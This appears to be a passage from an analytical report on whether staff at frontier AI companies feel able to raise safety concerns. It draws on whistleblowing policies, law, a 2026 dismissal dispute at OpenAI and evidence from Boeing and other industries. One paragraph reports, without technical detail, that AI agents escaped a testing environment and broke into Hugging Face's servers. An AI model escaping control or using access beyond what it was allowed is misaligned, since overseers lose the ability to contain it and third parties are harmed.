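The engineer's faulty test would normally count as a safety concern, because the policy's examples include gaps in launch processes. It would count as misconduct if someone had intentionally broken OpenAI's safety policies by testing the older model. The release is two days away, so a review without a deadline might well come too late. Even in a misconduct case, where OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two days, the acknowledgment might arrive after the model has gone on sale.

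OpenAI says safety concerns are often best raised in ordinary discussions about research and launches, because evaluating them takes a lot of context. That is reasonable, but it means most concerns still depend on how a manager reacts. In Park's experiment with an imaginary software company, a receptive manager increased willingness to report far more than a decentralized structure with formal channels did.

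Anonymity may also protect the engineer less than it appears. OpenAI says it cannot identify an anonymous reporter from the Integrity Line's metadata. But if only three people have opened the test log, a manager who reads the report can guess who wrote it. Anonymous channels protect reporters better when many people could have noticed the problem.

The promised feedback is weaker for safety concerns than for misconduct. Hospital staff who heard about errors and the changes that followed filed more reports. Staff who are told only that a review has ended don't learn what changed. OpenAI's compliance team is supposed to communicate outcomes "to the extent appropriate", which could mean a full explanation or hardly any.

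AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment, calls OpenAI's updated policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. It finds that OpenAI fully or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the 2024 version. The remaining gaps include having no appeal for people who disagree with the outcome and no published measure of how well the system works. It is also unclear whether employees could enforce the promise of non-retaliation in court where the law doesn't already protect them.

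### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the others

Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of its models. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. Staff can report anonymously through software from an outside company, NAVEX. Reports go to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive.

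Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two more channels: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, and a forum where employees can suggest safety improvements. The forum could suit an engineer who has a doubt but no violation to report. The same engineer might not use a narrow anonymous channel if they aren't sure whether a mistake in a test counts as a breach of the scaling policy.

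Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025, according to *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. But Google's code of conduct lists where staff can take concerns and includes a no-retaliation clause that also covers the extended workforce. Google privately gave the institute more detail, including how the company investigates reports and protects confidentiality. Meta and xAI had not published their policies by late January 2026.

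Private answers to a Future of Life Institute questionnaire suggest that the companies' whistleblowing policies have much in common on paper. In the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said they protect people who report in good faith, even if they aren't certain that a violation occurred. This matters for the engineer, who sees only a 10 percent chance that the old test missed a real flaw.

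In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), outside reviewers graded nine companies on governance and accountability. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D−. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F. The grades partly depend on how much a company discloses, because the reviewers relied mainly on public information and a company survey. A company with a good internal system that it never describes would get a poor grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey.

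Knowing whether employees use these channels is more useful than knowing what the policies promise. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, the outcomes, how satisfied the people who made them were, and what share of those people later left. It cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. In its 2025 campaign, AIWI found no major AI company that published such statistics, although Anthropic had informally given some figures to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

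A high number of internal reports is not necessarily a bad sign. AIWI also cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, which found that companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Edmondson similarly found that well-led hospital units had more recorded errors. Internal reports may let companies fix problems early, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and obey the law.

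### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report lawbreaking, which is a problem for AI safety because a company can do something dangerous without breaking any law. According to LawAI, California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects public and private employees who report legal violations inside the company or to a government agency. The engineer's company might not have broken any law by testing an older model.

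California narrowed this gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), the law protects reports of violations of its own requirements and disclosures of specific, substantial dangers to the public. It is unclear whether the engineer's doubt about a test would qualify. An employee who has to ask a lawyer whether a report is protected will probably feel less safe than one who already knows.

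According to AIWI, SB 53 also requires companies to offer an anonymous reporting channel, send the reporter monthly updates during an investigation, inform officers and directors about reports every quarter, and notify employees of their rights every year. The monthly updates are promising, given the hospital evidence on feedback. OpenAI doesn't explicitly promise monthly or quarterly updates in its policy, though AIWI notes that the company may provide them anyway.

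SB 53 covers fewer people than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, because it defines employees more narrowly. OpenAI doesn't limit its anonymous channel to the staff whom SB 53 covers, but other companies could. Before the law passed, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) noted that covering contractors and other outsiders may improve accountability, but that companies may then need additional reporting channels. Contractors at Spanish nuclear plants felt less free to raise concerns than employees did, so a law that excludes contractors may leave out the people who most need protection.

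The European Union protects a wider group. Its 2019 Whistleblowing Directive covers people who report possible breaches of EU law, including the AI Act. OpenAI's appendix for EU countries lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders among those protected. The directive protects disclosures to the media only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. In November 2025, the EU also opened a secure online tool for reporting concerns about AI companies.

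The EU's code of practice for AI developers goes beyond legal protection and gives examples of a healthy risk culture. One example is telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find. This targets the lack of awareness that AIWI found in its interviews.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some support from both parties, but it had not become law by late January 2026. Transformer wrote in December 2025 that the bill was unlikely to pass soon, partly because the Trump administration was focused on stopping states from regulating AI. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that the wording would matter a great deal. Protection for public health warnings, for example, might not cover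 worries about a dangerously persuasive AI.

Existing federal law can make internal reporting the riskier choice. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial regulation, protects only whistleblowers who go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), not those who report solely to their employer. AIWI cites research in which more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. This figure doesn't measure how often internal reporters suffer retaliation. Employers can only punish whistleblowers they know about, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if retaliation were rare.

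The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower provisions, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic later supported SB 53, so it evidently did not oppose all such laws.

### The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, OpenAI drew criticism for requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity. OpenAI later removed the requirement. In July, news outlets reported that insiders had also objected to nondisclosure agreements that appeared to require OpenAI's permission before staff could take concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such disclosures. It published its first policy on raising concerns a few months later.

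The exit agreements are good evidence about incentives because they were written terms with money attached. In the earlier example, speaking up was worth 15 to the engineer, and the expected harm from retaliation was 12 (20 percent of 60). If retaliation also included losing equity, raising the harm from 60 to 100, the expected harm would be 20 and the engineer would stay silent. We don't know how many employees stayed silent for this reason. The agreements covered public criticism after leaving, so they may have discouraged whistleblowing more than speaking up to a manager.

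In 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". Computer Weekly reports that they asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, support open criticism and not punish people who go public after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that people should use an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organization once an adequate one existed.

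That condition makes the letter easier to interpret than most public dissent. The signatories evidently thought that adequate internal channels didn't exist yet. It is still unclear from the letter whether most of their colleagues agreed, or whether the companies had ignored particular warnings.

### Resignations over safety

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in February 2026, some of the researchers responsible for safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week, warning of risks. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues still at the company endorsed Coxon's concerns.

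A public resignation is hard to interpret because the employee no longer has a job to lose. Someone may resign after a year of ignored warnings, or after arguing openly the whole time and losing. Endorsements from Coxon's colleagues are better evidence about fear, because those colleagues could still have suffered for speaking up. The endorsements suggest that at least some Anthropic employees felt free to criticize the company in public, but they may also mean that those employees had given up on persuading management in private.

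Fewer concerns reached the regulator from American nuclear plants where staff were more willing to raise them internally. If AI companies are similar, a wave of public resignations suggests that internal channels are not working well. But AI models also became more capable in 2026 and caused several serious incidents, so employees had more to object to. Resignations could have risen even if the channels worked as well as before.

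David Robinson, a safety worker leaving OpenAI after three and a half years, called the company's culture "broken" in an essay for *The Atlantic* on October 3. 650 KENI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) summarizes the essay. Robinson argued that repeated safety control failures are common in the industry and that AI companies should adopt standards as strict as those of nuclear power plants. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

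Robinson's criticism, as summarized there, is mainly about how cautious OpenAI is. That is separate from whether its employees speak up, because a company can listen to every concern and still take the risk. OpenAI had also recently delayed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said did not meet the company's safety standards. The delay shows that safety objections can stop a launch at OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether an employee had to raise the problem or routine tests caught it.

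### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The clearest dispute about retaliation began on October 1, 2026, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute relates to a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate.

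OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired committed a "breach of trust". As Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said its investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was part of his job. According to the researchers' open letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

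Both accounts involve contact with outsiders, so the main factual question is what the researchers were allowed to share. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns doesn't answer this. The policy protects reports to government authorities, but METR is a private nonprofit. It also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, but OpenAI had invited METR in. Without seeing the messages and the instructions the researchers had received, outsiders can't tell whether this was retaliation, ordinary enforcement of a confidentiality rule, or both.

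The three researchers write in a letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), that former colleagues are now afraid to work in ways that "until last week, were an integral part of working at OpenAI". Nuclear regulators call this a chilling effect, and it doesn't depend on who is right about the firings.

If that is accurate, OpenAI's employees used to speak quite freely. The account is notable because it comes from people who had just lost their jobs there, but dismissed employees are not neutral witnesses, and nobody has published a measurement of what their former colleagues now think. OpenAI could compare its staff's answers to an anonymous survey from before and after October 1. The number of calls to its Integrity Line would be a poor substitute, because the number of problems to report may have changed at about the same time. 650 KENI reported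 on October 5 that OpenAI had also paused training on its most advanced models until it had more safeguards in place.

### Star researchers and everyone else

On October 2, Curi said elite researchers at OpenAI and other companies had extraordinary influence. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had backed a petition on "pacing the frontier". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees told Axios that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers, though a spokesperson said the company's policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology.

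These researchers have unusual bargaining power. A few have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies struggle to replace them. In the model of the decision to speak up, they have a good chance of being heard, and dismissal would harm them less because a rival would soon hire them. The engineer with the faulty test may have neither advantage. In Swiss hospitals, too, senior doctors were much less likely than nurses in training to frequently withhold concerns. The outspokenness of famous researchers therefore doesn't show that junior staff and contractors speak up too.

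Signing a petition is also different from reporting a hazard. People who sign a petition about the pace of AI development aren't accusing a colleague of a mistake, and more than 1,000 people share the risk. The engineer would be alone in asking a team to delay a particular release.

In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

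OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if this put it at a disadvantage, and cited a delay in training a recent model.

These sources spoke to a journalist, possibly because they had lost faith in internal channels. But they also described open arguments inside the companies about whether to release or even train new models, so staff were voicing their worries internally. They seem to have felt futility more than fear, since they doubted that executives would act. The reporter found these two dozen sources because they were willing to talk, so we can't infer from them how common either feeling is.

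General worries about AI may also be unusually safe to express at these companies, because their leaders share them. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. An employee who says the same in a meeting is agreeing with senior management. Telling a colleague two days before launch that a test used the wrong model could be much harder. A survey of AI staff should therefore ask about general worries and specific problems separately, and a company whose staff often voice general worries shouldn't assume that they also report specific problems.

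## What competitive pressure does to reporting

### Pressure can strike any culture

A market culture is a set of lasting values, whereas competitive pressure depends on a company's circumstances. A company with a close-knit clan culture comes under pressure when it runs low on money or a rival announces a launch, while one with a target-driven market culture may face little pressure in a year when it is far ahead.

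In the earlier example, the engineer with the faulty safety test stayed silent once the chance of being heard fell from 30 to 20 percent. A rival's announcement of a release next Monday could cause that drop without changing anyone's values, because the lab would then lose more from a four-day delay.

Competitive pressure can also change a lab's culture. If every month is an emergency, new staff learn that deadlines come first, and the lab will eventually score as a market culture on a questionnaire.

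Pressure from financial markets can be studied separately because it changes from quarter to quarter. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared American firms that met or only just beat analysts' profit forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. A firm that only just reaches its forecast has probably pushed hard to do so. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the negative consequences of managing to quarterly earnings*, the data covered 868 firms and more than 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces. Magelssen (2017) reports that injury rates were about 12 percent higher at the firms that met or only just beat their forecasts. These firms had also increased workloads and cut discretionary spending.

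The 12 percent difference is in recorded injuries and doesn't measure workers' willingness to report them. The records come from employers, so if pressure also makes workers hide injuries, the real difference is larger.

### Accidents that workers kept to themselves

In *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?*, Probst and Graso (2013) asked 212 copper miners in the southwestern United States how many accidents they had experienced and how many they had reported. On average, the miners had experienced 2.84 accidents and reported 0.49, or about 17 percent.

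Miners who felt more pressure to produce had more accidents and reported fewer of them to the company. They also viewed reporting more negatively. A manager who relied on the company's accident log could therefore mistake the most pressured crews for the safest.

The miners supplied all these figures themselves, so common-method bias is a risk. A miner who resents the company may complain about pressure and also remember more accidents. Still, the study compares the accidents miners experienced with those they reported, which most research on reporting does not do.

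An Italian study by Petitta, Probst and Barbaranelli, *Safety culture, moral disengagement, and accident underreporting*, linked under-reporting to culture type. It used data from 1,033 employees in 28 organizations to examine moral disengagement, which is how people excuse their own breaches of moral standards, perhaps by telling themselves that a small accident harms nobody. Employees who made more such excuses about safety left more accidents unreported. A "bureaucratic" safety culture was associated with fewer excuses and a "technocratic" one with more, and these excuses fully accounted for the relationship between culture and under-reporting.

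The study's bureaucratic culture resembles hierarchy, and its technocratic culture is probably the closest of its five types to market culture, though only loosely. The result favors hierarchy, unlike the American hospital surveys, possibly because accidents are clearly defined events, for which reporting rules work best.

### What the railroad study measured

*Further Validation of Safety Culture Measurement Tool for Improving Safety* (Sherry, 2018) reports two surveys of a commuter railroad with 1,800 employees, which received 447 and 478 usable responses. Staff who thought productivity came before safety had 4.9 times the odds of reporting an accident.

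In this study, "reporting" an accident meant telling the survey about one from the previous three years. The study therefore measured how many accidents people remembered having. It didn't measure whether they told the railroad, so it doesn't show that pressure makes people more likely to do so.

The 4.9 figure also overstates the difference in risk because it is an odds ratio. Sherry gives a relative risk of 3.35 for the same comparison. Together, the two numbers imply that about 40 percent of staff who saw productivity put first were in the high-accident group, compared with about 12 percent of those who saw safety put first.

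Even this difference is fragile, because it comes from splitting answers into "high" and "low". When Sherry used the full scale for safety versus productivity, its correlation with accidents was only −0.08 in the first survey and −0.03 in the second, neither significant. The correlation with near misses was more consistent, at −0.29 and −0.24. Staff who thought safety came first tended to remember fewer near misses, though a recent near miss may also have changed their view of the railroad's priorities.

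Staff who felt less free to report had 6.1 times the odds of disclosing injuries in the survey. Sherry suspects that the workplace discouraged reports, but warns that the result could be due to chance. The law requires railroads to report injuries, but workers can be disciplined over an injury, so they have good reason not to report it.

### Boeing's reporting channels in 2024

Boeing is a useful case because it had formal reporting channels and a delivery schedule to meet. After two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, Congress required the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to convene an expert panel on safety management at makers of large aircraft. The panel's February 2024 report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, draws on seven staff surveys, more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and over 250 interviews with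 Boeing and FAA employees.

Boeing had launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports, in 2019. The panel found that employees doubted its anonymity, were confused about which reporting system to use and preferred to tell their manager. The panel couldn't verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the concerns managers heard. People who filed a report didn't consistently learn the outcome.

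Managers who decided on pay, promotions and discipline could also end up investigating reports from their own chain of command. Some employees hesitated to report safety concerns because they feared retaliation. Staff feared managers yet preferred to confide in them, perhaps because a trusted supervisor can be less frightening than a form that might reach someone else.

The panel paid particular attention to "unit members", more than 1,000 people at Boeing who approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganized their management to protect their independence. The panel thought this helped but still left managers able to retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who gets furloughed. Some unit members said their leaders' behavior had changed or they had received new assignments they hadn't asked for. An AI company's safety testers are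 in a similar position if the people who want to release a model also influence the testers' pay.

The panel calculated that product safety made up about 4 percent of the 2022 annual incentive award for Boeing's executives.

The panel didn't report what percentage of employees feared retaliation. Some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel also didn't compare busy periods with quiet ones, so its findings don't show that schedule pressure caused the distrust.

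A later case does show such pressure. FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, a unit member correctly determined that a 737 MAX didn't comply with the standards, and a Boeing employee then pressed the unit member to sign off on it so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

### What has changed at Boeing

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate for the two years before the accident. The board also asked the FAA to convene another independent panel on Boeing's safety culture, CBS News reported.

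Boeing has since changed Speak Up in ways that address several of the expert panel's criticisms. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) says that reports no longer go to the filer's direct manager. Employees can track their reports on a private dashboard, which matters because feedback was the best predictor of reporting in hospitals.

Boeing's Speak Up reports rose by 220 percent from 2023 to 2024, and by 2025 had nearly quadrupled from their 2023 level. Most of the growth came in 2024, the year of the accident. Reports that year were 3.2 times the 2023 number, so the increase from 2024 to 2025 was at most about 25 percent. Boeing sees the growth as a sign of increasing trust. In *Boeing's Report on Speakup Culture*, Radical Compliance suspects that the accident was part of the reason, and points out that Boeing didn't publish the actual number of reports.

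Staff may also have moved their concerns from one channel to another. Suppose employees used to take 90 concerns to their managers and 10 to Speak Up, and now take 68 to managers and 32 to Speak Up. Speak Up reports would have risen by 220 percent, but employees would still be raising 100 concerns in total. The shift could still be an improvement if Speak Up keeps better records than managers do.

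Boeing's survey of unit members is more informative than the number of reports, because a defined group answers the same question each year. The share who felt that someone had interfered with their work in the past 12 months fell from 13.9 percent in 2022 to 12.1 percent in 2023 and 8.9 percent in 2024. An outside company ran the survey with FAA oversight, and 67 percent of the more than 900 people invited in 2024 responded. Those who didn't respond may have been more worried about interference. About 50 respondents in 2024 still felt that someone had interfered with their work.

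General morale has improved too. In an earlier staff survey, only 27 percent would highly recommend Boeing as a place to work, and employees distrusted senior leaders, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing sets new values after ‘brutal’ employee feedback*. Boeing's *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026) reports that 79 percent were proud to work there by November 2025, up 12 percentage points. But Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) says employees still wanted leaders to be more visible, listen and take action. Pride is also a poor measure of reporting, since a proud employee may be reluctant to make the company look bad.

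Boeing publishes some of the figures that campaigners want from AI companies. In the year to October 2025, its ethics office received 4,624 requests for an investigation, of which 3,324 contained enough information to investigate, according to Boeing (2026). The other 28 percent were too vague to investigate, and vague reports may be more common when people are afraid to give details.

In November 2026, Boeing's safety chief said the company had to stay close to factory workers to keep difficult safety information flowing as output rises (Reuters, *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information*, 2026). The FAA is meanwhile returning more authority to Boeing to certify its own aircraft (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026). Higher output will be a harder test, so if interference keeps falling as production grows,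 that will be better evidence of change than anything from 2024.

One lawsuit closely resembles the engineer's situation. Popa (2026), in *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit*, reports an allegation that Wisk Aero cut FAA-required software testing to meet a deadline, then fired the manager who reported this internally. If the allegation is true, Boeing's new reporting portal didn't protect a manager at its subsidiary.

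### Which culture types AI companies resemble

No frontier AI company has published scores for the four culture types, so assigning a company to a type is a guess based on what the company and its staff have written about it.

OpenAI looks most like a mixture of adhocracy and market cultures. Its policy is that safety concerns are often best raised in ordinary discussions of research and launches, and its leading researchers have unusual influence. Both suggest the flexibility of an adhocracy. Employees' fears that executives will choose profits over safety point to a market culture. OpenAI also has board committees and written procedures, as a hierarchy would, but a departing safety worker called for standards as strict as those of nuclear plants, which suggests that rules don't yet dominate.

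Anthropic seems to have more of a clan culture. Several employees publicly backed a departing colleague's criticisms while staying at the company, and leaders share many of their staff's worries about AI. It also has detailed rules for managing the risks of its models and competes with OpenAI for customers. Google DeepMind belongs to a large corporation with a general code of conduct, so it may have more hierarchy, but there is very little evidence for that.

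The mixtures lead to different predictions.

| Mixture | Possible example | What should help reporting | What could go wrong under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adhocracy and market | OpenAI | Staff are used to arguing about research and strategy | With few fixed rules, a concern that threatens a date depends on one manager's reaction |
| Clan and adhocracy | Anthropic | Trust makes people less afraid, so they withhold less | People hesitate to criticize a friend's work or slow down a shared mission |
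| Hierarchy and market | Google DeepMind | Procedures oblige staff to log clearly defined faults | People keep doubts and judgments to themselves |

BP's American refineries are a warning about the first mixture, since workers there feared repercussions despite the company's "entrepreneurial culture". The survey of high-risk industries by Colley and colleagues suggests that an AI company with strong targets might do better by building trust than by only adding procedures, though the survey measured incidents, not reporting.

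The differences between companies may be smaller than they appear in the table. When one company announces a powerful new model, its rivals come under pressure in the same week. A company's staff could easily differ more between a quiet month and the week before a launch than they differ from a competitor's staff on an ordinary day.

### Mission, equity and scarce talent

Many people join AI companies because they believe in the mission, which can make it harder to object. Suppose the engineer thinks a four-day delay would help a less careful rival, and rates that harm at 15. The expected harm from the faulty test is 50, so the net benefit of rerunning it is 35. With a 30 percent chance of being heard, the expected benefit of speaking up is 10.5, less than the 12 the engineer expects to lose from retaliation. The engineer stays silent and can see this as the responsible choice. Petitta and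 colleagues studied excuses of this kind, though the engineer's reasoning might be correct.

Devotion to the mission can also make employees more likely to speak up. An engineer who joined the company to prevent harm might rate the expected harm from the faulty test at 70 instead of 50. Speaking up is then worth 16.5, even after allowing for the rival. So the effect of devotion depends on whether employees think the mission is to build AI safely or to build it first.

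Equity discourages dissent mainly because employees can lose it. Suppose the engineer has $1 million in shares that will vest over the next few years. If a delay lowers the company's value by 0.1 percent, it costs the engineer $1,000. If there is a 10 percent chance that the old test missed a flaw that would lower the company's value by 5 percent, releasing the model without a new test costs the engineer an expected $5,000. As a shareholder, the engineer should want the delay. But if speaking up carries even a 3 percent chance of being fired and losing the unvested shares, it costs the engineer an expected $30,000, far more than either of those amounts.

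A company could keep large equity awards but make them less likely to discourage dissent. It could guarantee that anyone dismissed within, say, a year of raising a concern in good faith keeps their shares until an independent reviewer has examined the case.

A shortage of talent should make dissent less risky, but probably only for the few star researchers whom rival labs compete to hire. In the October 2026 survey of AI workers, fear of being blacklisted was a common reason for staying silent. Good job offers can also make people speak up less, because someone who can start elsewhere next month may prefer leaving to arguing.

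An AI company could use an anonymous survey to test whether equity leads staff to withhold concerns. The survey would ask whether they had withheld a concern in the past month, and whether a large block of their shares was about to vest or had just vested. If people withhold concerns more often just before vesting than just after, equity is probably part of the reason. The survey should ask only for broad date ranges, so that nobody can identify respondents.

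### How a lab could test itself

The obvious way to find out whether culture predicts reporting is to compare companies, but there are too few of them. Statisticians test a correlation *r* among *n* organizations by calculating

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With five labs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5 percent level (*t* > 3.18). Culture would have to account for about 77 percent of the variation in reporting, far more than in any of the large studies of hospitals or nuclear plants. Even if the five labs differed in important ways, the study would probably not find a significant correlation.

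In one lab with 40 teams, a correlation of only about 0.31 would be statistically significant. Reliably detecting a real effect takes more teams. A lab would need about 52 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the 0.38 found in American nuclear plants.

These calculations assume that the teams are independent, but teams in the same department share a director, deadlines and gossip. Suppose the 40 teams belong to eight departments of five, and that departments account for 30 percent of the variation in both culture and reporting. The uncertainty then grows as if the number of teams had shrunk by a factor of

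1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.36

The 40 teams provide about as much information as 29 independent ones, so the correlation has to reach roughly 0.37 to be statistically significant. The analysis should allow for this smaller effective sample, or compare teams only with others in the same department.

The outcome measure should be what people do rather than what they say about themselves. The lab could plant harmless faults, such as a wrong version number in a test log, and count how many each team reports. Because the lab knows how many faults it planted, it won't mistake a month with more problems for one in which staff were more willing to report them. Staff should know that these drills happen but not when, and no one should use the results to punish individuals. Afterward, the lab should survey staff anonymously about which faults they noticed.

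One round of drills would give only a rough estimate of any single team's reporting rate. If a team normally reports 60 percent of faults and gets five in a quarter, chance alone will typically move its measured rate by about 22 percentage points. After eight quarters and 40 faults, the typical error falls to about 8 points.

Repeated measurement can also separate the effects of culture from those of pressure. The lab could survey each team's culture every six months and record how close in time each planted fault was to a release or a rival's launch. Suppose a team reports 60 percent of faults in quiet weeks and 35 percent in the two weeks before a launch. The team's lasting values can't explain the drop, because they were the same in both periods. If the drop is smaller in teams with more of a clan culture, then culture may protect reporting against pressure. To reduce the risk of reverse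 causation, the lab should compare each team's culture score with its later reporting.

Some events affect every team at once. If the lab dismisses someone who had raised a concern, reporting may fall in all 40 teams. Comparing teams would not reveal this drop, so the lab should also track its overall average. If five labs ran the same drills, researchers could study 200 teams, but any conclusion about the labs' overall cultures would still depend on five companies.
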